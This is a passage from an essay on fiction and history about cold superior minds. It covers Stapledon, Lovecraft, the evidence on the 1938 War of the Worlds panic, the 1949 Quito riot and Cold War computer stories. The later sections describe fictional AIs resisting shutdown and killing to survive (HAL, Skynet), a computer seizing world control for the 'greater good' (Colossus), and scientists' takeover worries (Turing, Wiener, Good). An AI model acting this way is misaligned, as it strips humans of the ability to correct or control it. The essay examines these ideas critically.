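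Kant would have been half right about the Brains, because clear thinking eventually shows them that they are missing something but doesn't make them kind. They understand what they lack only as a colour-blind man understands that other people see red. Still motivated by curiosity, they use the surviving Third Men they hold captive as raw material for a new species, the Fifth Men. The Fifth Men turn out far better than the Brains, with ideals that Stapledon places as far beyond ours as ours are beyond an ape's.

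### Odd John

In Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935), the superior mind belongs to John Wainwright, a doctor's son in a northern English suburb and a mutant born after eleven months in the womb. At nearly five he still cannot walk, but he wants to know how far you would have to go in a straight line to get back to where you started. The narrator, a journalist whom John calls Fido, cites Beresford's "unhappy Victor Stott" as an example of one-sided development and promises a mind that is both more superhuman and more broadly human.

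John is nine when he first kills a man. He is climbing out of a rich neighbour's house with stolen jewels when Smithson, a policeman and a friend of his, shines a torch on him and cheerfully tells him to come down. Hanging by his fingertips, John realises for the first time that ordinary people could not conceive of his purpose in life, and that arrest would put an end to it. He asks after Smithson's sick wife, then drops on him and stabs him through the heart. He hates doing it but feels no remorse. *Time*'s review attributed the killing to self-defence, presumably as a joke.

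John, who seemed to feel very little as a child, goes naked into the Scottish Highlands as an adolescent to find out what he is. He nearly dies, learns to hunt, kills a stag with a bone-tipped dagger and bursts into tears. He had always been able to look at his own pain from outside and even enjoy it, and had assumed that everyone could. When he realises that ordinary people can't, pity for them overwhelms him. He stops loathing the human species and comes to think of it as a noble animal in a situation too difficult for it, like a stag in the driving seat of a car.

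Despite this pity, John kills people. On a voyage to find others of his kind, he and two companions risk their boat in a storm to rescue the crew of a sinking steamer. The sailors become curious about the boat and promise to speak up for their rescuers at the inquiry. John shoots the two on board, and his companions shoot the rest. Later they want an inhabited Pacific island for their colony. They claim to be gods, and John uses a hypnotic technique to make the islanders, men, women and children, climb onto a funeral pyre and gladly die.

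John defends the shootings. He agrees that human beings should die rather than kill others of their own mental order. But he points out that they kill wolves and tigers so that "the far brighter spirits of men may flourish", and he thinks his own kind is entitled to do the same to us. He asks whether the narrator would have let a world of clever, lovable and violent apes prevent the founding of a human one. His argument rests almost entirely on moral distance. He has principles and feels sympathy for the people he kills, which shows that sympathy alone is not much protection.

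John also says that people would destroy the colony if they found it, and he is right to be afraid, since six great powers eventually send warships. But his argument also depends on the idea that a difference in mental order can cancel an innocent person's claim to live, and John, who gains by the result, judges that difference himself. The argument looks shaky even on his own terms, because he put the colony's chances at less than one in a million and so killed all these people for something he expected to fail.

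The narrator protests that the shootings are no better than the political and religious murders of ordinary history, then decides that John must somehow be right. He excuses the islanders' deaths by saying that European settlers would have brought prayer books, rum and disease and killed them more slowly. Wells had made a similar comparison with Tasmania to shame his readers. Black Gate's *Let's Found a New Species* objects that a reporter shouldn't condone or keep quiet about the murder of a policeman, and points out that John's first recruits, an excitable African boy and an expressionless Asian girl, are racial stereotypes of the period. Stapledon may have meant the narrator's doglike loyalty to worry readers, and he subtitled the book "A Story Between Jest and Earnest". According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Stapledon, Olaf*, some critics think it is the best novel about a superman.

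### Lovecraft's universe

Stapledon treated values as something a mind can perceive or fail to perceive, but the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who died in 1937, thought there were no values in the universe to perceive. YogWiki's *Lovecraftian Philosophy* reproduces part of a letter he wrote on 5 July 1927 to Farnsworth Wright, the editor of *Weird Tales*. He based all his tales, he wrote, on the premise that human laws, interests and feelings have "no validity or significance" for the universe as a whole. He found it childish to give other worlds human passions and standards, and he counted good and evil among the "local attributes" of a temporary species. In a letter of 1928, which the writer Scott Edelman quotes, he called the humans in his stories only incidental "properties", like stage furniture.

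None of the four explanations quite fits Lovecraft. They all treat a mind without restraint as something that needs explaining, but he would find an alien with human scruples odd. The explanation that aliens have different goals comes closest, though Azathoth, the god at the centre of his universe, is mindless and can't pursue any.

Lovecraft's premise that kindness is only a local human custom does not show that other species would be unkind. They may have customs of their own, and some of those might be kind. He also applied the premise inconsistently. He thought human standards meant nothing to the universe, yet he confidently ranked human races and held that Black people were biologically inferior.

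His short novel *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936) is less bleak than the letter. Explorers in Antarctica dig up the bodies of the Old Ones, a race that came from the stars, and dissect one. Others wake, kill the men in the camp and dissect one of them. The narrator eventually forgives them, deciding that they were scientists who had done nothing that people would not have done in their place. He learns that the Old Ones had bred shapeless creatures called shoggoths to do their heavy labour, and that the shoggoths grew intelligent and rebelled, much like Čapek's robots. The Old Ones put down that revolt, but a surviving shoggoth kills the Old Ones who woke and chases the explorers out of the city. The "shoggoth" picture of chatbots takes its name from these creatures.

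## 1938: the Martian broadcast and what the evidence says about panic

On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio adaptation of The War of the Worlds, forty years after H.G. Wells's novel was published. The play probably frightened several hundred thousand listeners, but very few of them seem to have fled. The next morning's newspapers reported that it had terrified the country, and people still cite it as proof that a story about merciless invaders can cause a mass panic.

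### An evening of dance music

Welles was 23 and ran the Mercury Theatre on the Air, a weekly drama series with no sponsor and a fairly small audience. He wanted a play that sounded like a real crisis breaking into the evening's programmes. Howard Koch, who wrote the script, moved the landing to Grovers Mill, New Jersey, and the invasion to the present day. CBS found the draft too believable and insisted on about 28 changes, many of them to the names of real institutions.

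The whole script is in Hadley Cantril's *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), a Princeton psychologist's study of the listeners. An announcer names the play and its author, and Welles reads a version of the novel's first page. Then comes a weather forecast, followed by a dance band at a New York hotel. A bulletin interrupts the band to report explosions on Mars. The band starts again, and soon the network breaks in with an interview with a Professor Pierson, who puts the odds against intelligent life on Mars at a thousand to one. (Wells's astronomer had said a million to one.)

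A reporter called Carl Phillips next describes a metal cylinder half buried on a farm, while the farmer rambles and the police push back a crowd. The end of the cylinder unscrews, something with tentacles climbs out, and a heat ray sets fire to the onlookers. Phillips's line goes dead mid-sentence. The actor playing him had prepared by listening repeatedly to a recording of a reporter watching the airship *Hindenburg* burn. The Martians then destroy the state militia and cross into New York, where an announcer on a roof describes poisonous smoke coming towards him, then coughs and falls silent.

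Anyone with a clock could have worked out that the broadcast was fiction. The programme ran from eight to nine, but well before it ended Phillips read out a telegram timed at 9:15. He and the professor also drove eleven miles to the farm in the time it took to air one bulletin and 20 seconds of swing music.

CBS identified the play as fiction four times, but not between the opening and a break more than half an hour later. Two large surveys found that 40 to 50 percent of listeners tuned in late, according to *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"* (Potter, 2003), an article for the US National Archives. Many of them missed both the announcement that it was a play and the speech that followed, about intellects "vast, cool and unsympathetic". The listeners most likely to mistake the play for news had therefore heard the least about what the Martians' minds were like.

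### Cantril's interviews and Herzog's idea

Cantril was an associate director of the Princeton Radio Research Project, which was funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. The director was Paul Lazarsfeld, a psychologist who had emigrated from Austria, and the other associate director was Frank Stanton of CBS. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) uses archival records to trace how the three came to study the broadcast. Stanton heard the climax on his car radio, wrote a questionnaire at his office that night and had interviewers at work the next morning. Cantril's book drew on this survey, a national poll by George Gallup's institute, about 12,500 newspaper articles and long interviews with 135 people.

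The interviewers knew in advance that 100 of those 135 had been upset. Interviewing such people is a sensible way to find out why they took fright. According to Potter's summary, listeners said that the broadcast hadn't sounded like a play, that they trusted professors and officials, and that they knew the places mentioned. They had also grown used to bulletins interrupting programmes a few weeks earlier, when Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in Munich.

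But interviews chosen in this way cannot show how common the fright was. According to The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*, A. Brad Schwartz, a historian of the broadcast, found that Cantril had deliberately oversampled frightened people and ignored survey data from listeners who knew the broadcast was fiction. Ignoring the survey data is the more serious charge, because researchers often oversample the group they want to understand, and this does no harm as long as nobody mistakes that group for the whole audience.

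The book's best idea came from Herta Herzog, a project researcher then married to Lazarsfeld. She interviewed frightened listeners in November 1938 and wrote a memo on "checking up", her term for what they had done to find out whether the news was true. Almost a year later, Lazarsfeld urged Cantril to build the book around it. He thought the panic itself was unremarkable and found it much more interesting that frightened people had been unable or unwilling to check. Cantril asked Herzog for about three more days of work and told Lazarsfeld that her reward would be his admiration and "a eulogistic footnote".

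In the finished book, the listeners who did best had what Cantril called critical ability, which he linked to education. They discovered that the broadcast was a play by checking it against other evidence, such as the view from the window, another station or the newspaper listings. In a clip that WNYC Studios replayed, the entertainer Steve Allen recalled that he, his mother and his aunt believed the broadcast and burst into the lobby of their Chicago hotel. People there were reading, smoking cigars and dozing, which struck him as inconsistent with the end of the world.

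Listeners who checked the story were fooled less often, but that doesn't prove that checking was the reason. Someone who already half suspects that a broadcast is a play is more likely to look up the listings. Checking could also mislead. One listener saw a street full of cars and supposed that everyone was escaping, while another saw an empty street and supposed that wrecked roads were holding up the traffic.

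### Counting the audience

Cantril estimated the audience at about 6 million. According to *Radio*, Time's review of his book, 1.7 million people (28 percent of the audience) took the play for news and 1.2 million (20 percent) were frightened.

The ratings company C. E. Hooper found a much smaller audience. It telephoned 5,000 homes that evening and asked what people were listening to. According to WNYC's *75 Years Ago, 'War Of The Worlds' Started A Panic*, about 2 percent named a play, Welles's programme or something else that pointed to CBS. In a country of about 130 million people, 2 percent would be 2.6 million listeners, assuming everyone in those homes was listening. Cantril's figure of 6 million would be 4.6 percent of the population, and Potter's higher range of 9 to 12 million would be 7 to 9 percent.

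The gap is too large to be chance, because the random error in a sample of 5,000 is less than half a percentage point here. Cantril attributed it to Hooper reaching only homes with telephones. This was a reasonable point, since only about 37 percent of American homes had one in 1940. But for the national figure to reach 4.6 percent, about 6 percent of the homes without telephones would have to have been listening, three times Hooper's rate. That seems unlikely for a serious drama series competing with the week's most popular comedy show, and many of the poorest homes had no radio either.

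Hooper's survey also has the advantage that it asked people what they were doing at that moment. The surveys Cantril used asked them afterwards, when newspapers had already reported that the whole country had been listening. Cantril admitted that this could have affected their memories.

None of the people Hooper reached said they were listening to a news broadcast. If Cantril's proportion were right, about 28 of the 100 homes should have had someone who believed it was news. That gap is large, even allowing that the comparison isn't quite fair. Some of the calls must have come before the Martians landed or after the break, and a terrified listener might have let the phone ring or just answered "CBS".

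Stanton's interviewers visited people in person, so his survey could have settled the matter without depending on telephones, but CBS never released the data. Michael Socolow, one of the two historians who studied the archives, told WNYC Studios that the survey found hardly anyone had heard the play and that those who had knew it was a drama. But the survey also supplied most of Cantril's evidence about which listeners had critical ability, so at least some people in it must have been fooled. Stanton also worked for CBS and suspected that night that people would accuse the network of stirring up the public, so a small number would have suited him.

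A smaller poll from the same evening is too small to show whether Hooper's figure or Potter's range is more accurate. Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'* reports that when the phones began to ring at the *Long Island Daily Press*, the paper called 50 people and found four who were listening, none of them upset. The article treats this as support for Hooper, but four in 50 is 8 percent, which is closer to Potter's range.

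If Hooper was right about the size of the audience and Cantril was right that a fifth of it was frightened, the broadcast frightened roughly half a million people, or about one American in 250. That is less than half of Cantril's total.

### What frightened people did

Cantril's estimate of 1.2 million frightened listeners changed as people repeated it. *Time*'s reviewer opened with 1,200,000 listeners who "ran for the exits", looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly, but Cantril had estimated only how many were frightened, not how many acted on their fear. The review also reported that the play scared 80 percent of those who heard it in the South and 72 percent in much of the Midwest. These percentages are hard to reconcile with a national figure of 20 percent, but they fit the smaller group who had taken the play for news, about 71 percent of whom were frightened nationally.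 The reviewer probably confused the two groups.

W. Joseph Campbell, a media historian at American University, also objects to the original figure. Campbell (2010) says it counts people who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", and argues that no data support the usual claim that the programme fooled more than a million people. In the Big Think interview *Halloween's Media Myth*, he added that Cantril never defined those words and that none of them means panicked. "Excited" can mean thrilled as well as agitated. Campbell also points out that, even by Cantril's numbers, most of the audience was not afraid.

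Some people did act. Time retells Cantril's case of a student who was driving back to college from a date in Poughkeepsie, New York, when he heard that something had landed near Princeton. He turned round to rescue the girl and covered 45 miles in 35 minutes, an average of 77 miles an hour. He drove through Newburgh, a town of 31,000 people, without noticing it.

Most of the recorded activity took place on the telephone. New York's police headquarters received an estimated 2,000 calls in 15 minutes, and the *New York Times* counted 875 of its own. Trenton's city manager complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated radio, that calls had crippled the police department's lines for about three hours. Calling the police to ask whether an invasion is real is what Herzog called checking up, though reporters took the calls as a sign of hysteria. Later investigators found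 no rise in hospital admissions in New York, and nobody has confirmed any deaths.

The letters people wrote afterwards are a better guide to their feelings, although people with strong feelings are more likely to write. The University of Michigan Library's *War of the Worlds Fan Mail* holds 1,349 letters sent to the Mercury Theatre, and the FCC received more than 600 others. Schwartz went through both sets and found that about 27 percent came from people who had been frightened or had seen others panic. In Salon's *America's original fake-news outrage* (2015), an extract from his book, he concludes that the broadcast frightened only a small fraction of its audience and that the mass panic was largely a myth. He thinks it briefly misled a good many people, whereas Pooley and Socolow wrote in *Slate* that "almost nobody was fooled".

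Potter reports that 91 percent of the letters to the Mercury Theatre about the broadcast were positive, as were 1,086 of the 1,770 that reached CBS's main station. One man in South Dakota told the FCC that he had not jumped out of the window or broken his arm fleeing his apartment, and that he had enjoyed a fine play.

### Who gained from the story

Newspapers had lost advertising to radio throughout the Depression. In an article that Bunk's *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* reprints in part, Pooley and Socolow argue that publishers exaggerated the panic to show advertisers and regulators that radio was irresponsible. The *New York Times* scolded broadcasters in an editorial, "Terror by Radio", and a newspaper trade journal warned that radio had yet to prove it could handle news. The Library of Congress (2016) attributes a similar theory to some media analysts.

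A motive is not proof, and much of the coverage has a more ordinary explanation. Newsrooms were nearly empty late on a Sunday, so many papers ran stories that the Associated Press had compiled from anecdotes sent in by its offices around the country. Printed together, strange incidents from different cities read like a national event. Some papers, including ones in Chicago and Salt Lake City, did report that little had happened locally.

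The researchers also had a financial reason to find a panic. By the autumn of 1938 the radio project had overspent, had published little and was about to ask Rockefeller for more money. Lazarsfeld later recalled that "something had to be done". Within a month of the broadcast he and Cantril had won a special grant of $3,000 with a proposal whose title already included "mass hysteria". Pooley and Socolow say that Cantril then insisted on a dramatic style and exaggerated the extent of the panic. The first chapter of his book, *The Invasion from Mars*, describes "a few horrible hours" in which people from Maine to California believed that the end of the world was near, although the play lasted one hour and the invasion took up only part of it. George Orwell repeated the claim of a few hours in his review of the book.

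After that, nobody had much reason to correct the story. It helped CBS, which was selling advertisers on its power over listeners. Welles apologised the next morning, but in later life he described houses emptying and people wailing in the streets. Socolow thinks audiences like the story too, because it lets them feel cleverer than the people of 1938. H. G. Wells was one of the few early doubters. When he met Welles in Texas in 1940, he asked whether there had really been a panic or just Halloween fun.

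### Quito, 1949

A broadcast in Ecuador just over ten years after Welles's play had a much worse outcome. On the night of 12 February 1949, Radio Quito interrupted its music with news of an attack from space. Friends of Ecuador's *War of the Worlds*, which reprints a *Miami Herald* article, describes how Leonardo Páez, a well-known local musician and broadcaster, pretended to report from a square in Cotocollao, just north of the city. In the story, a long green arm came out of the craft before a bolt of light burned him up mid-report.

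*Time* reported that people poured half-dressed into the streets, and police and firemen apparently set off to fight the invaders. Radio Quito then admitted the broadcast was only a play. A crowd attacked the building the station shared with its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, and burned it with people trapped inside. The army used tanks and tear gas to restore order. An Associated Press report in the Herald-Journal, *Ecuador Mob Kills 6 After Radio Fright* (1949), counted at least six dead and 15 injured. *Time* and the wire reports quoted in *The War of the Worlds in Ecuador* put the dead at 15.

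These people died because the crowd was furious at the trick, not in a stampede away from Martians. But the fury makes it hard to argue that nobody had believed the play. Listeners would also have found it harder to check the story in Quito than in New York. *El Comercio* had reportedly printed false stories about strange objects in the sky in the days before, so a listener who checked the newspaper could have found support for the hoax. Police cars racing out of town would have seemed to confirm it.

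No ratings company surveyed Quito by telephone that night, and some of what people remember comes from Páez. *Los restos de la memoria* (Rodrigo-Mendizábal, 2021), a study of how the event is remembered, is organised mainly around a novel he wrote. Some residents evidently realised quickly that the broadcast was a hoax. It is unknown how many others believed it, but the fire is a good enough reason not to conclude from the American case that such broadcasts are harmless.

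### Afraid of what?

The Princeton researchers found that fewer than a third of the frightened American listeners thought the invaders came from another planet. Most thought that the Germans were attacking or that a natural disaster had struck. They were afraid of war, which had nearly broken out in Europe a month earlier, and the Martians' cold intelligence had little to do with their fear.

The frightened listeners also thought they were hearing the news. Both broadcasts are therefore weak evidence about how ordinary fiction affects people, because a cinema audience knows the film is invented. Most of the Americans who knew Welles's play was fiction seem to have enjoyed it. It could still have left them slightly more afraid of Martians, or of the future, without their noticing, but Cantril would have had to compare them with similar people who had not heard it to find out. Researchers have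 since run experiments of that kind on stories about AI.

To judge a claim that a story terrified the public, it helps to know how many people saw or heard it and what the frightened ones did next. Newspapers had no reliable information on either when they reported a panic on the morning of 31 October 1938.

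## 1945 to 1991: the computer becomes the cold mind

After the Second World War, writers gradually gave computers the traits Wells had given his Martians: a powerful intellect, no feelings and no interest in what people want. Computers were new, enormous and often military, and few people had seen one. Some scientists who worked on them also warned that machines might one day take control, and borrowed from stories to explain how.

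In the 1950s the cold minds still mostly came from space. In Don Siegel's film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), based on a novel by Jack Finney, people in a small California town tell their doctor, Miles Bennell, that a mother or an uncle is an impostor. Seeds from space have grown into giant pods that copy people as they sleep. Each copy has the person's face and memories but no emotions. A psychiatrist who has already been replaced recommends the change to Bennell, saying that life is simple without love, desire, ambition or faith.

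The copies' lack of sympathy explains only why nothing holds them back. Their goals also differ from ours. They replace people because this is how their species spreads, and they bear the town no ill will. Kant might have admired them, since he thought that minds free from passion would be good. Critics still disagree about whether the pods stand for communists or for the conformist Americans who were hunting communists, but in both readings the copies look like the neighbours. Wells had used a four-foot head to show his readers a mind without emotions. Siegel could show one using only actors with flat voices, and a computer could speak that way too.

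The astronomer Fred Hoyle and the television producer John Elliot combined the alien and the computer in *A for Andromeda*, a BBC serial of 1961. A British radio telescope picks up a signal from the direction of the Andromeda galaxy, and a young scientist, John Fleming, works out that it contains instructions for building a computer, which the government then builds. The machine kills a laboratory assistant and provides instructions for growing a living copy of her, who acts as its go-between. It also helps to design missiles, so ministers are reluctant to listen when Fleming warns that it is working for somebody else. He finally smashes it with an axe.

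Here too, the harm comes from different goals. The senders never need to leave home, because human curiosity and military rivalry make an invasion fleet unnecessary. Later writers kept the computer but dropped the signal. *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a sceptical commentary from the public broadcaster GBH, describes the modern fear as one of a superior alien who comes "from our own midst" rather than by spaceship.

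### Robots with rules

Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and science-fiction writer, thought most such fears were silly. He had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. He pointed out that people put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, and he expected engineers to build safeguards into robots too. His story "Runaround" (1942) sets out three laws that every robot must follow. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

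In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a mathematician teases the robot psychologist Susan Calvin for having a "Frankenstein complex", the fear that a creation will turn on its creator. Mary Shelley's own creature turns on people only after they mistreat him. The mathematician concedes that the fear has some justification, which is why the First Law exists. Asimov rejected the idea that rebellion was inevitable, but he agreed that a robot without safeguards would be dangerous.

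In "Little Lost Robot," men at a space station work near radiation that is harmless in short doses, but the robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The engineers therefore order some robots whose law omits the clause about inaction. Calvin sees at once that such a robot could commit murder. It could drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then let it hit him.

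Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) imagined robots that followed the protective part of such a rule and could not be stopped. Humanoids arrive in an American town under orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They do all the work for free, but they also stop people from driving or using kitchen knives, and they fit doors that only a humanoid can open. A girl gives up the violin because the humanoids play it so much better. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them to save people from themselves after his discoveries had led to a terrible war. He tries to destroy them and fails, and after they operate on him too, he no longer remembers why he wanted to. The hero pretends to be happy to avoid the same operation.

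Williamson's story is about faulty instructions, and it is the strongest challenge so far to the idea that a superior mind will be safe as long as it cares about us. The humanoids' purpose is human welfare, but their rule leaves out everything people want besides safety and gives nobody the right to refuse. Asimov came close to the same idea in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where the machines that run the world economy quietly push their opponents out of important jobs. Calvin concludes that the machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole and have decided that humanity needs them in charge. The politician she tells is horrified, but she thinks it may be wonderful.

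By the early 1960s Asimov's side seemed to be winning, at least among writers. Ascher (1962) surveyed stories about computers for a trade magazine in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*. Rebellious machines were an old subject, as in Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", where a chess machine strangles its inventor when it loses, but Ascher found that they were no longer a major theme. She left out robots, which might have changed the result, and quoted an anthologist who credited Asimov's laws with making robots obedient. The stories she read dwelt more on human responsibility, including the need to give careful instructions. In one, a computer system keeps running an evacuated city and gets in the way when the inhabitants try to return.

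The public may have been slower to relax. Ascher quoted a local newspaper that reassured anxious readers that "one can always pull out the plug". Two years later, Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) listed among the main fears about computers that they would become intelligent enough to leave most people in a humiliatingly inferior position.

### What the scientists borrowed

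The British mathematician Alan Turing had raised the same fear in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought we would have to expect them to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*.

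Turing did not explain why the machines would want control or what they would do with it. In another talk that year, quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even then we should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us. None of the four explanations covers this worry, because a perfectly kind machine that hurt no one would humble us just as much.

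Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought that machines that learn could be dangerous. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat the man who wrote it after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener took this as evidence that a machine can go beyond what its maker understands. He added that machines work much faster than people, so we may not find out what one is doing until it is too late to stop it. He argued that if we cannot correct a machine while it is running, we have to give it the right purpose at the start.

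Wiener used W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) to explain how a machine's purpose could be wrong. A couple acquire a dried paw that grants wishes, and they ask for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company is offering them £200. They wish him back, hear his ghost knocking at the door, and use their last wish to send it away. In Wiener's milder industrial example, a factory programmed for maximum output makes so many bottles that its owner goes bankrupt.

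In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener applied the same point to nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering using learning machines to decide when to launch their missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. Unless the game's definition of victory included survival, the machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side. He also doubted that "failsafe" devices were enough, because they guard only against dangers that people have already recognised.

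In the story, a holy man enchanted the monkey's paw to teach people not to defy fate, so the cruelty may well be intended. Wiener's machine would do harm through faulty instructions alone, which makes his argument stronger than the story he used to illustrate it. He also borrowed a comparison with slavery. We want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and clever Greek slaves must often have managed their Roman masters. Better instructions would help with a machine that follows orders, like the paw, but not with one that disobeys, like the slave.

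Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal later in 1960. He argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will and can only carry out what people put into it. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison with slaves, but a much weaker one to the example of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner without any will of its own.

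I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, was more hopeful. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good predicted that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

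That proviso matters a great deal, but Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage usually leave it out. Good doesn't say what would make the machine docile. He seems to expect its makers to learn how to control it by asking it, which would work only if it were already willing to help them. Still, he opened the paper by stating that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it curious that so few people outside science fiction discussed the possibility, and recommended sometimes taking science fiction seriously.

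Barrat also learned from Good's longtime assistant that Good later changed his mind. In notes from 1998, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because competition between countries would prevent anyone from stopping.

### HAL

Fiction soon borrowed from Good in return. According to Virginia Tech, where he later taught, he advised the director Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* quotes a passage from the novel, which Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, in which Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains. One of the results is HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship to Jupiter with two astronauts awake and three in hibernation.

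HAL reports a fault in a piece of equipment, but the astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him, but he reads their lips through the window. He kills Poole outside the ship, turns off the life support of the three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman gets in through an airlock and removes HAL's memory units one by one, while HAL says he is afraid. USC's *2001*, part of an online project on computers in film, describes HAL as a sympathetic and even endearing character until the killings.

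The makers of *2001* gave different reasons for what HAL does. Kubrick told Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that HAL broke down emotionally because he "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". Kubrick said most advanced computer theorists believed that a machine that was cleverer than people and could learn from experience would inevitably develop fear, love, hate and envy. On this account, HAL kills because he has too much feeling, like Čapek's robots after Dr Gall altered them.

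Clarke's novel puts more blame on the mission's planners, who gave HAL faulty instructions. They told him the real purpose of the voyage and ordered him to hide it from Bowman and Poole, and the strain of lying makes him malfunction. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* finds the same explanation in early drafts of the script and in the sequel, *2010*. When the astronauts threaten to disconnect him, HAL also acts to protect his own existence, and he decides to remove the source of his frustrations "without rancor—but without pity".

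In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay first published in the 1990s, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) considers how a court might judge HAL. He points out that the law requires a murderer to have a guilty purpose, belief or negligence, but not to feel anything, so being cold-blooded is no defence. Dennett thinks a machine could be responsible only if it could also reflect on its own beliefs and desires, as HAL apparently can. He considers whether madness or something like brainwashing might excuse HAL, then offers a defence of duress. HAL has never been unconscious and may not know that he could wake up again, so disconnection would look like death to him. He may also believe that the mission would fail without him.

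This defence might cover Poole, who was plotting against HAL, but it is much weaker for the three sleeping astronauts, who had threatened nobody. If HAL killed them to protect the mission, he was weighing lives against his orders, as a ruthless commander might. The novel's account fits the killings better than Kubrick's, since wounded pride hardly explains why HAL would attack people who were asleep. But the film leaves out most of the novel's account, and many viewers just remember HAL calmly refusing to open a door.

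In *2001*, people have more to fear from their own computer than from the aliens. Kubrick told Gelmis that beings millions of years ahead of us would be as far from people as people are from ants, and he wondered how an ant would understand the foot that crushes its anthill. Wells had used the same gap to explain why his Martians kill, but Kubrick's aliens help apes become human and send Bowman home as something more than human.

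### Pulling the plug

Bowman can disconnect HAL, but the computer in Fredric Brown's earlier story "Answer" (1954), which is less than a page long, can't be switched off. Engineers connect all the computers on 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. The machine answers that there is one now. A man jumps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Dr Charles Forbin builds a supercomputer to control America's nuclear missiles and seals it inside a fortress so that neither enemies nor frightened or foolish people can interfere. In the film, Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to talk to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus later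 orders executions, and it sets off warheads in their silos when it catches people trying to disarm them.

Colossus says in a speech to the world that "the object in constructing me was to prevent war" and that it has succeeded. It has killed thousands to save millions, and it promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease. Its makers asked for peace but never said that people should stay free, so faulty instructions explain most of what it does. But Colossus also has a view of human welfare, which it defends in terms of the greater good, so it is not really an amoral mind, even though it will kill people who disagree. It resembles the Martians of excellent character whom the *Spectator* writer had imagined in 1897.

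In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), which people still name in surveys about AI, an American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war, then sends a killing machine back in time to murder the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". He warns that the machine feels no pity, remorse or fear, and that nobody can bargain or reason with it, a description that would fit Wells's Martians almost word for word.

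Reese says too little to settle why Skynet kills. People built it to destroy threats, and it may have defined threats too broadly, in which case its instructions were faulty. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives a clearer motive. Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Its goal is now to survive, which differs from its makers' goal, and it lacks the sympathy that might have made it hesitate.

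In the sequel, the human resistance captures a Terminator of the same model and reprograms it to protect the boy it would once have killed. The boy orders it to stop killing people, so it shoots them in the legs instead. By the end, it has learned enough about people to understand why they cry. Cameron evidently thought that a machine's orders could determine whether it was a monster or a guardian, which is a more hopeful view than Wells offered of the Martians.

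HAL, Colossus and Skynet all turn violent after people try to disconnect something, whereas Wells's Martians attack unprovoked. A computer starts out under its makers' control, so a writer who wants it to rule must first free it, and the attempt to switch it off is a convenient turning point. It also answers the newspaper that told its readers they could always pull out the plug, since a machine clever enough to worry them would probably have thought of that too.

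### Neither friend nor enemy

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem doubted that people could work out what a superior mind wanted. In *Solaris* (1961), an ocean that covers a planet seems to be a single living thing. Scientists have studied it for about a century and filled libraries with theories. An eruption once killed 106 explorers, and some people demanded a nuclear attack on the ocean in retaliation, although nobody knew whether it had noticed the explorers.

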